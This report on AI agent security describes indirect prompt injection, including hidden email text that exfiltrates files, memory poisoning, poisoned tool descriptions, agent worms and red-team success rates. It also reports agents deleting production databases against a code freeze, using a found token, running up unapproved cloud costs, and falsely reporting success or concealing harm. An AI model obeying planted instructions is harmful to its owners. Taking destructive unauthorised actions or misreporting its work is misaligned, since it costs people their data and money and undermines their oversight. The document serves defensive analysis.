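Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the states are relying on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. These laws let them act without a specialised AI agency, which gives some support to Kyle's view that one institute need not handle every harm. But the states sue after people have allegedly been hurt, whereas an institute that tests models early may find a problem before release.

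A deception claim also changes how a bypassed guardrail can be used in court. In the liability example from Qi and colleagues, the bypass might help the company by shifting blame to the user, but the states cite easily bypassed guardrails as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false. A company that tells parents its chatbot is safe may therefore be held responsible for attacks as well as accidents, because parents are unlikely to think the promise covers only one.

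## How deployed agents are hijacked and how often it works

How often a company is held responsible for attacks on its agents depends on how easily outsiders can hijack the agents and how often outsiders try. People have hijacked agents thousands of times in tests, and security companies have found criminals attempting it on the open web. It is much less clear how often these attacks succeed against agents in real use.

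### From a stranger's email to a sent file

When the design firm's owner asked on Thursday for a summary of the unread mail, the software around the model fetched the messages and added them to the context window, which already held the owner's request. One message contained the stranger's white-on-white paragraph. The owner couldn't see it, but the model could still read it because it received only the text, without the colour.

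The model then had to choose its next step based on everything in the window. It had been trained to follow instructions, and the stranger had phrased the paragraph as one. The model sent the software requests to find the payroll and pricing files and then email them. The software confirmed that the assistant had permission to open files and send mail, which the owner had granted for ordinary work. The files went out from the firm's own account, and the stranger didn't need a password.

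Anthropic describes almost the same attack in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report it published on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

Researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from the direct kind, which the user types. Published success rates often mix the two.

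### Why the fix for databases doesn't work here

Websites once had a similar problem with their databases. A shop that lets customers look up an order might build a database command by pasting in whatever the customer types. Someone who types part of a command instead of an order number can make the database do something else, such as return everyone's orders.

Programmers solved this by sending the command and the customer's text separately. The shop's program first sends the command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure. The customer's text arrives afterwards and can only fill the blank. Even if the text is a valid command, the database treats it as an order number and finds no match.

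A language model has no such blank, because nothing fixes the structure before the stranger's text arrives. Developers mark which parts of the context window come from the user and which from a tool, but the model has only learned from examples to give those marks weight. The stranger's text also has to influence the output, or the assistant couldn't summarise an email. A message saying that a meeting has moved to Tuesday should change what the assistant tells the owner, and perhaps what it puts in the calendar, but a message asking for the payroll file should not lead it to send the file. Within the model, only learned judgement separates the two cases.

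Check Point, a security company, also says that models fail to distinguish cleanly between data and instructions, according to SecurityBrief. Bruce Schneier, who elsewhere objects to worst-case thinking, wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks," as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, the AI news site The Decoder reports.

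Some agents are still much harder to hijack than others, because developers can train the model's judgement and restrict what an agent may do once it has read a stranger's text.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent can follow an attacker's instructions without the attacker gaining much. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities, all present in the design firm's assistant, that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

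Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft. If the assistant had worked only on a public enquiries mailbox, with no access to the firm's files or the owner's mail, the stranger could still have hijacked it but would have found little worth taking. If it had read only documents the owner had written, the stranger's instructions would never have reached it. If it had been able to write summaries but not send anything out, it might have copied the salaries into the summary, but only the owner would have seen them.

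It is easy to leave one of these open by accident. A colleague who forwards a stranger's email brings untrusted content into an internal mailbox. Even with outgoing mail blocked, an agent that can load a picture from any website can send data to that website, because the picture's web address can itself contain data. The owner may also create the combination one tool at a time, by adding a web browser to an assistant that previously only read private files.

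The security firm PromptArmor showed the three working together in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in a demonstration that Willison describes. The researchers hid instructions in tiny print on a web page that looked like a technical guide. When the agent read the page, it collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, then used its own browser to send them to a site the researchers had chosen. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, similarly combined an outside email, internal files and a way to send data out.

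The trifecta tests for data theft, and an agent that passes it can still do other damage. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a fake marketing email gets an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data is stolen, but the user misses the deadline. An attacker who wants to delete or alter something needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and has permission to make the change. Removing the ability to send mail from the design firm's assistant would have protected the payroll file from theft, but an attacker could still have used the assistant to delete any files or messages it had permission to delete.

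### Hijacks that last or spread

A hijack can continue after the context window closes if the agent has memory; otherwise it ends there, although any damage remains. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work by the security company Forcepoint on how an agent can store hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and retrieve it weeks later, during an unrelated task.

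Suppose the stranger's email had said only that the firm's accountant had a new address, without asking for files. The assistant saves the address in its notes. Three weeks later the owner asks it to send the quarterly figures to the accountant, and it sends them to the stranger. The owner's request is genuine, and nothing in the assistant's context window looks like an attack then. Deleting the email wouldn't help, because the false address is still in the notes. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions might also have missed the email when it arrived, since a change of address is ordinary in an email.

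Third-party tools create a similar problem. Many agents let their owners add them, and each tool's description goes into the context window whenever the agent might use the tool. Anyone who controls that description, including an attacker who breaks into the toolmaker's systems, can repeatedly put text in front of the model. An owner who checks every email carefully may never look at a tool description, and the description can change after the owner approves the tool. SecurityBrief reports that Check Point also warns about ordinary software flaws and supply-chain weaknesses in the software around a model.

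A hijack spreads when an agent can write somewhere that other agents read. The design firm's assistant could forward the stranger's email to the firm's clients, whose assistants would then receive it from a known contact. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2024 research on "worms" that spread between agents in this way. *Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies in which researchers stress-tested agents. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and agents passed libellous claims to one another.

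### The public competitions

One of the largest tests of hijacking was a contest held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get 22 models to break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools, a set of rules and a forbidden action, such as showing one patient's medical records to another. Contestants saw the agent's responses immediately and could revise their attacks.

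More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total, and contestants broke every model repeatedly. The researchers mostly report success rates per session, and contestants could try several times in each session. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, with success rates of 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. One plausible explanation is that developers had spent years training models to refuse users and much less time training them to distrust what a tool returns.

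The attacks were also easy to reuse. The researchers selected 4,700 successful ones and ran them against 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. A single attack per scenario made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten attacks most models failed in nearly all of them. An attacker without much skill could therefore often succeed by copying someone else's attacks. More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack.

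Gray Swan's next large competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, allowed only indirect attacks. Most scenarios made these harder by requiring the agent to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no sign of it. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout the competition, so contestants were not running out of weaknesses to find.

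The contestants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action to cause. The stranger who wrote to the design firm had to guess what the assistant could do and what the files were called. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. The competition didn't test attackers who exchange several messages with an agent and adjust to its replies, so the bound doesn't cover them.

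### Success rates in developers' own tests

Newer models resist attacks from these competitions much better. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic reports that attackers targeting Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. Most of the successes involved agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with attackers succeeding 9.2% of the time after fifteen tries. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

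Filters on Anthropic's models complicate the comparison between companies. They detect dangerous requests about hacking and biology and pass them to an older Claude model, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. This probably didn't matter much, since attacks succeeded about equally rarely whichever model answered.

A more serious limitation is that the list of attacks was fixed, so the test gets easier as models improve, until an update makes it harder. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen tries for Claude Opus 5. The Fable 5.1 card, which used a later version of the test with hundreds of new attacks, gave a rate of 4.8% for the same model. The new attacks probably account for much of the difference.

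#### A trained attacker with 200 tries

Anthropic also reports a harder test on programming agents, using an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic calls this test adaptive, although Shade was trained only against the older models.

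The table shows results with and without *probes*, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything resembling a planted instruction before the model acts on it. All the models had extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Successful tries, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful tries, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
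| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than the other models on the fixed list, where attacks on programming agents running it succeeded only 0.3% of the time after fifteen tries, but it did worst of the three against Shade. The two tests used different scenarios, so the drop isn't a precise measure of how much a trained attacker gains, but it is a good reason not to choose a model by its score on a fixed list. Sonnet 5 resisted Shade best even though it comes from a less capable line of models, which fits the 2025 competition's finding that capability is a poor guide to resistance.

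With probes, Fable 5.1 failed in about 160 of the 8,000 attempts, down from about 740. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios, which may matter more to someone who needs to succeed only once.

Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they plan to attack, and repeated attempts make an attacker easier to notice. The second reason is weaker for email, because an attacker can make a thousand attempts by sending one message to each of a thousand inboxes, and no owner sees more than one.

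#### How results change with more tries

Estimating an attacker's chance of success over many attempts from the success rate of one can be misleading. When Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on an agent that used a computer through its screen, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 25. The likely reason for the difference is that some situations are easy to exploit, while in others nearly every attack fails. An owner who knows only the average can't tell which of these situations their agent is in.

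In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts to hijack the same model succeeded. By September, Shade was succeeding in most of its programming scenarios against the newer Fable 5.1. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the newer model is weaker, but it suggests that a perfect score may mean little once attacks improve.

#### Agents that use a browser

Browser agents have improved more clearly. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that attacks on a browser agent without safeguards succeeded 3.7% of the time, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The improvement was uneven, since Mythos 5 still had a rate of 29.7%. Safeguards lowered Opus 4.8's rate to 0.5%, VentureBeat reports. With safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

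According to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic developed its current browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on newer models. Low attack success rates in such a test may partly reflect outdated attacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

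OpenAI's system cards have contained less on this. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, has one relevant score, for resistance to known attacks that arrive through connected services. VentureBeat reports that it fell from 0.998 for the previous model to 0.963. If the score is the proportion of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI also described its test for GPT-5.2 as using "known" attacks. It has done adaptive testing too, with the attacking model it used to train GPT-5.6, so a single score understates its work. But a customer comparing the two companies' cards would be comparing different kinds of test.

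### Attempts in the wild

The evidence on how many people try to hijack agents, which success rates don't measure, comes mostly from security companies. They watch their customers' traffic or search the web for traps set for agents.

Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* reports that indirect prompt injections "rose fivefold in 3 months". The figure refers to detections of longer malicious texts between March and May 2026. The headline gives no starting number, so the rise could be from ten detections or ten thousand. Detections can also rise because a company has more customers, its detector has improved, or more researchers are running tests. Check Point sells protection against these attacks, which is another reason to want the underlying counts. The trend is believable, but it doesn't show how likely a given agent is to meet an attack.

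*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found live websites with hidden text meant to push visiting AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such payments are generally final, so attackers avoid the difficulty Herley described in turning access into money. Hidden text also costs almost nothing to publish and can reach any number of agents, so even a tiny success rate might be profitable.

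These sites are better evidence of criminal intent than a count of detections, because a researcher testing a product has little reason to ask passing agents for money. They don't show how many agents visited, how many of those could make payments, or whether any paid. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were also developing tools for indirect injection. Ready-made tools would make attacks easier for people who couldn't write their own.

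### Demonstrations and confirmed losses

Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on real products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and one of the four attacks used poisoned memory. EchoLeak and the Antigravity attack were also demonstrated on real products. Each demonstration shows that a stranger's text could trigger a harmful action in a product people were using, with its real permissions. This is stronger evidence than a success in a simulated scenario, but the researchers choose the victim in a demonstration, and they usually choose themselves.

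If Microsoft is right that EchoLeak affected no customers, it was a serious vulnerability that caused no loss.

Attacks that caused a loss are much less well documented, and nobody knows how many there have been. The lack of reports doesn't mean there have been none. Criminals have no reason to publish their successes, and a company that loses data through its assistant may not realise how it happened or may not want to announce it.

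The 2026 competition offers some evidence that victims could miss a hijack. Thousands of attacks made an agent do something harmful and then give the user a normal-looking answer. Most agent products record the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues note that these records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively. The owner of the design firm received an ordinary summary on Thursday. If the payroll file later appeared online, the owner might well blame a stolen password.

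Payments triggered by hidden text are easier to notice than data theft, because money leaves an account. If attacks like the ones Zscaler found were succeeding on a large scale, victims should eventually complain, so a continued lack of complaints would be modest evidence that few agents are paying. A lack of complaints about stolen data would be much weaker evidence that few thefts succeed, because the owner still has the original file.

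Some widely reported "AI attacks" with confirmed victims are not cases of agent hijacking. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies in which the intruder used AI for much of the hands-on work. The intruder did not need to hijack an agent belonging to the agencies, and limiting what the agencies' own assistants could read would not have kept the intruder out. Counting such cases as prompt injection would overstate how well established hijacking is as a cause of loss.

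## Harm deployed agents do without an attacker

Deployed agents have deleted live databases and run up large bills with no attacker involved, while prompt injection has few confirmed victims. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software for developers. These agents often have broad permissions, and developers' tools record their actions in detail.

### How an ordinary task goes wrong

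Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and to label each with one or more types of mistake.

In 27% of the episodes, the agent misread the request, usually by filling a gap in the wording with a plausible guess. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent built a single page that kept loading as the user scrolled. The owner of the design firm left a similar gap by not mentioning contracts.

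An agent can also understand a request but do more than the user asked, which happened in 10% of the episodes. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it. In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke a limit the developer had stated. One developer wanted a minimal change to let a database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full procedure for restructuring the database. A stated limit is text in the context window, so the model may give it too little weight. The limit can also drop out of the window, as Summer Yue's instruction to ask first probably did.

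A destructive shortcut gets the agent past an obstacle by removing something valuable. For example, an agent that runs out of disk space might delete the largest folder, which holds the only copy of last year's projects. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, studied such behaviour by rebuilding 96 reported incidents as offline simulations and running current models in them. Some of the simulations that the models often failed had a safe way to finish the task, though the task didn't mention it. In those simulations, the agents still caused harm in 67% to 100% of sessions, depending on the model.

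The agents seldom appeared to recognise the danger. In 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, the agent never mentioned the hazard in its own text before acting, although in 64 of them a tool had already returned information revealing the hazard.

An early error can also spread because later steps rely on it. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy photos to another drive and delete the originals, but some of the files are only small placeholders for photos stored in Apple's iCloud. The agent copies the placeholders instead of the photos, confirms that the copies match the placeholders, and deletes the originals. Wang and colleagues recreated a reported deletion of this kind and tested two coding products on it. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, using GPT-5.6-sol, both lost the files in all three attempts. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not repeat the mistake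 in the researchers' own test software.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to make such an error. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 50-step task would have a 39% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Finally, an agent can falsely report success, as in 23% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. The model writes its report from the text in its context window, and nothing forces it to check the result first. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 only to add code to a live service. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have undone the change. A false report can make the damage worse by delaying the repair. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

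### Three accidents in real use

#### Replit deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

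The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. He tried Replit's rollback function and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

The deletion was possible because the agent's development work could change the production database, which the live application used. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones. The code freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin complained that Replit offered no way to enforce it.

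When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after some queries returned nothing. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database was a cause. They built an application whose automated tests used the live database, and a matching version whose tests used a temporary one. Five current models wiped live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. This supports the reported cause, though it can't establish exactly what happened in Lemkin's session.

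#### PocketOS loses its bookings

PocketOS makes reservation software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a practice copy of the system). The company's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

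The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete production data. The agent's command took nine seconds to delete the production database and, with it, the recent backups.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware.

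Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest route produced one with more access than the job required. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could reverse them, but the API the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

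In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

#### A cloud bill goes unnoticed

Al Hasan and Biswas describe a slower accident, in which a developer asked Claude Code to set up services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, for a development dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data or the prices. It chose a database meant for large companies at $375 a month and set up other services twice, all without warning the developer.

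The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill that should have been about $30. The agent could order paid services without anyone approving the price, and backups don't protect against this kind of loss.

### Incident catalogues sorted by cause

Wang and colleagues collected reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 in which an action the agent chose had caused harm or served an attacker. An adversary was involved in 109 of them, but 88 of those were among the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the real world, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections.

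*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives a more even split. It contains 487 records made public between 2022 and early September 2026, and it separates real harm from demonstrations, and accidents from attacks. The table compares the two catalogues and leaves out a few cases in which researchers' own disclosures or tests had real consequences.

| Cases with real harm | No attacker | Attacker |
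|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 62 | 10 |
| Kumar and colleagues, all records | 87 | 92 |
| Kumar and colleagues, only generative AI systems that acted | 34 | 44 |

The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, while Kumar and colleagues have a category for misuse. Kumar and colleagues' full list also includes attacks in which the AI system was only the target, and 44 records about machines that don't use generative AI, such as robots. Wang and colleagues include the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve a deployed agent.

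A third count, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, identifies 344 verified cases affecting businesses between September 2023 and May 2026, of which 188 (55%) had no external attacker. Cyera sells data security to companies, and Kumar and colleagues' employer sells agent security. Accidents account for a large part of the known harm in all three catalogues, but whether they are the majority depends on what each catalogue includes.

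The underlying reports can also be wrong. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) covered a reported deletion at a Swedish broadcaster, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster's own investigation had blamed human error. They also corrected 76 of the 253 records they first collected, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model.

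### What developers report

Most mistakes in everyday use are minor. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% of their episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted changes the developer had not yet saved to it.

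Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 problem reports that users had filed about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, none of which required an attack. They rated 326 of these (60%) as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss.

These results are compatible, because few people file a public report when an agent misunderstands a request and then corrects its mistake. Tang and colleagues' logs include such episodes, so they are a better guide to how serious a typical mistake is. The problem reports are more useful for learning what serious failures look like.

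Tang and colleagues' severity figures are approximate. Their labelling model's severity ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time, and damage that a developer discovered after the session would not appear in the log. The sessions also come only from developers who chose to make their logs public.

Mistakes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken limits and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, while the share from faulty code shrank. One possible reason is that developers can train models against automatic code tests more easily than they can measure whether an agent respected a user's wishes.

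### Tests with and without an attacker

A test can make accidents and attacks equally likely, though they aren't in real use. An early example is OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark for agents that operate a computer. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) explains that OS-Harm covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour. Scoring these separately matters because a model that refuses a criminal's request may still delete the wrong file for an honest user.

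*OSGuard* tests only honest requests. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took tasks that an agent could already complete and added a hazard to the computer, such as a file the agent might overwrite, while leaving a safe way to finish. The agent completed all 45 tasks, but it completed 17 of them (38%) unsafely. Its score would have been perfect on a benchmark that measured only completion. The researchers designed these situations to be hazardous, so the failure rate would be much lower on ordinary tasks.

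Tests also differ in how they define spontaneous harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) counts only goal-directed steps towards a harmful outcome and excludes errors that a more capable model would not make. The deleted contract thread might not count under that definition, even though the owner's loss is the same.

Wang and colleagues' simulations allow the most direct comparison on recent models. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which each model caused the reported harm. When the researchers removed the hazard or the attack, the overall rate was 1% or less for every model.

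| Model | No attacker | Untrusted instructions | Malicious or altered tools | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% | 37% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that all five models caused more harm without an attacker than when they encountered untrusted instructions, the category that includes prompt injection. But the result depends on which attacks the comparison includes. Malicious or altered tools were the most harmful cause for every model, and across all attacks, three of the five models did at least slightly worse with an attacker than without one.

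The prompt injections were also mostly copies of previously reported attacks. Developers may have trained newer models to resist them, and a real attacker could try something else. The low rates for untrusted instructions therefore resemble fixed-test results, which adaptive attackers have often overturned. An ordinary hazard, such as a shared database, doesn't adapt to better models, so the accident rates are less likely to understate the problem in this way.

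### Why accidents and attacks are hard to count together

Catalogues probably undercount hijacks because stolen data is easy to miss or keep quiet about. Accidents can also go unnoticed or unreported, as with the six-month cloud bill, but the person who suffers one often has a reason to complain publicly about the vendor.

Researchers publish demonstration attacks that harm nobody, and these can distort totals that also count real losses. Of Kumar and colleagues' records of generative systems that took actions, 24% involved real harm. Excluding those that came from one prolific security researcher's website raised the share to 31%.

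Small mistakes mostly go unrecorded. Tang and colleagues could detect a mistake only if the developer objected in the conversation, so they missed any that developers quietly corrected themselves. An office worker who moves a misfiled email back presumably leaves no record of the mistake either.

Catalogues also count large and small events equally. Kumar and colleagues record a campaign once whether it has one victim or thousands, so equal numbers of accidents and attacks would not mean equal numbers of people harmed.

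The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has published how many tasks agents perform or how many of those tasks expose them to an attack. Suppose, with invented totals, that the 62 accidents and two prompt injections Wang and colleagues counted came from 100 million tasks, and that agents met a planted instruction in 10,000 of them. Accidents would then occur in about 0.6 of every million tasks, and hijacks in 200 of every million tasks that contained a planted instruction, a rate more than 300 times higher. Accidents would still be far more common, but only because so few tasks contained a planted instruction, and attackers could change that by planting more instructions.

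### What the evidence shows about frequency and severity

Accidents have probably caused more real incidents than prompt injection so far. Even if Wang and colleagues found every accident, their catalogue would have to be missing 60 successful injections for injections to match accidents, and more if it is also missing accidents. It could be missing that many, since a good injection leaves little evidence, so the conclusion is only moderately secure. It also doesn't extend to all kinds of attack, because Kumar and colleagues' catalogue contains slightly more attacks with real harm than accidents.

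Serious accidents are rare in any one session but can still be numerous across many sessions. In 20,574 sessions, Tang and colleagues found 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse, or about one in every 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a million sessions would produce more than 500 such cases. This rough estimate is for coding agents up to April 2026 and may not apply to newer models or to agents that handle email.

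The number of incidents is also a poor guide to total damage, because accidents and attacks tend to cause different kinds of harm. Data loss was the most common result in Wang and colleagues' 72 real-world cases, occurring in 32 of them, while ten disclosed data. Of the 76 prompt injections that researchers demonstrated, 44 disclosed data. Lemkin and Crane eventually got their data back, but a leak like that of the payroll file is permanent. The average successful hijack could therefore be worse than the average accident, though the catalogues have too little information on financial losses to confirm this.

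Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks. The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database by mistake would also have let an attacker delete it.

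## Controls that work against both attacks and mistakes

Limiting what an access token can do is one case of a broader rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, proposes that builders treat an agent's model as an untrusted component and enforce limits in the software around it. These limits apply whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, an error or a misaligned aim.

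Operating systems already treat programs this way. They check each request to open a file against the program's permissions, so they don't need to predict what the program will do. Security engineers call the part that does the checking a *reference monitor*. The monitor, its rules and the software they depend on form the *trusted computing base*, which has to work correctly for the limits to hold. The model stays outside this base and is treated as untrusted, which means the limits should hold even if it behaves badly, not that it is malicious.

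By this standard, an instruction to the model, such as Jason Lemkin's code freeze or Summer Yue's request that OpenClaw confirm before acting, is not a limit. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers are moving towards boundaries that a system's structure enforces. Popular products do not yet fully enforce such boundaries. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context window and ran their file-access checks with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text.

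### Ways to limit an untrusted model

*Least privilege* means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. An assistant summarising unread mail needs to read the inbox but not the payroll folder. Least privilege is easier to apply to a phone app than to an agent, because the app does a fixed job and its developer can list the permissions in advance. An agent gets a new job with every request, so its permissions would have to change each time.

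*Complete mediation* means that every request passes through the check and no unchecked route has the same effect. If the software checks outgoing emails but not calendar invitations, the assistant can still send a stranger the firm's prices in an invitation.

*Information-flow control* governs what happens to data after the agent obtains it. The software labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it, and the label follows the data. A price list marked "internal" could then appear in a summary for the owner but not in an email to a competitor. Language models make this difficult because when a model reads ten documents and writes a paragraph, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced it. The cautious choice is to give the paragraph all ten labels, but after a few steps almost everything carries every label and the rules block useful work.

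*Separating instructions from data* has a precedent in computer hardware, which can mark memory as either code to run or data that programs may change, but not both. Data from a stranger then can't simply be run as a program. Nobody has built an equivalent for a context window, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep the two apart. Even perfect separation wouldn't stop attacks that work through false data, such as a wrong address for the firm's accountant. It also wouldn't have prevented the deletion of the contract thread, because no stray instruction caused it. The other three measures can limit mistakes as well as attacks.

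These controls all fail if an agent can change its own limits. Amp, a coding agent, could edit the settings file that listed which commands it could run without approval, so a planted instruction could make it approve its own commands.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses attacks that hijacked eleven products or features, including Amp, ChatGPT's memory, Cursor and Claude Code. According to its summary table, all eleven attacks violated secure information flow, and in six the agent had more privilege than it needed. Three attacks involved incomplete mediation, two involved tampering with the trusted part of the system, and two involved human error. These counts are approximate because some case descriptions name principles that the table omits.

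One of the attacks resembles the payroll leak. A stranger sent a Microsoft 365 Copilot user a message with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot searched for other private material and hid what it found in an ordinary-looking link, which sent the data out when the user clicked it.

Copilot had too much privilege, since a request to summarise one message let it search the user's other mail. Mediation was incomplete because nothing checked whether the user had authorised the search. Information flow control failed because private data could go into a link to a stranger's website. The paper suggests cleaning up links and requiring approval before Copilot opens sensitive data, but describes both as partial remedies, since, for example, nobody can list every safe web address.

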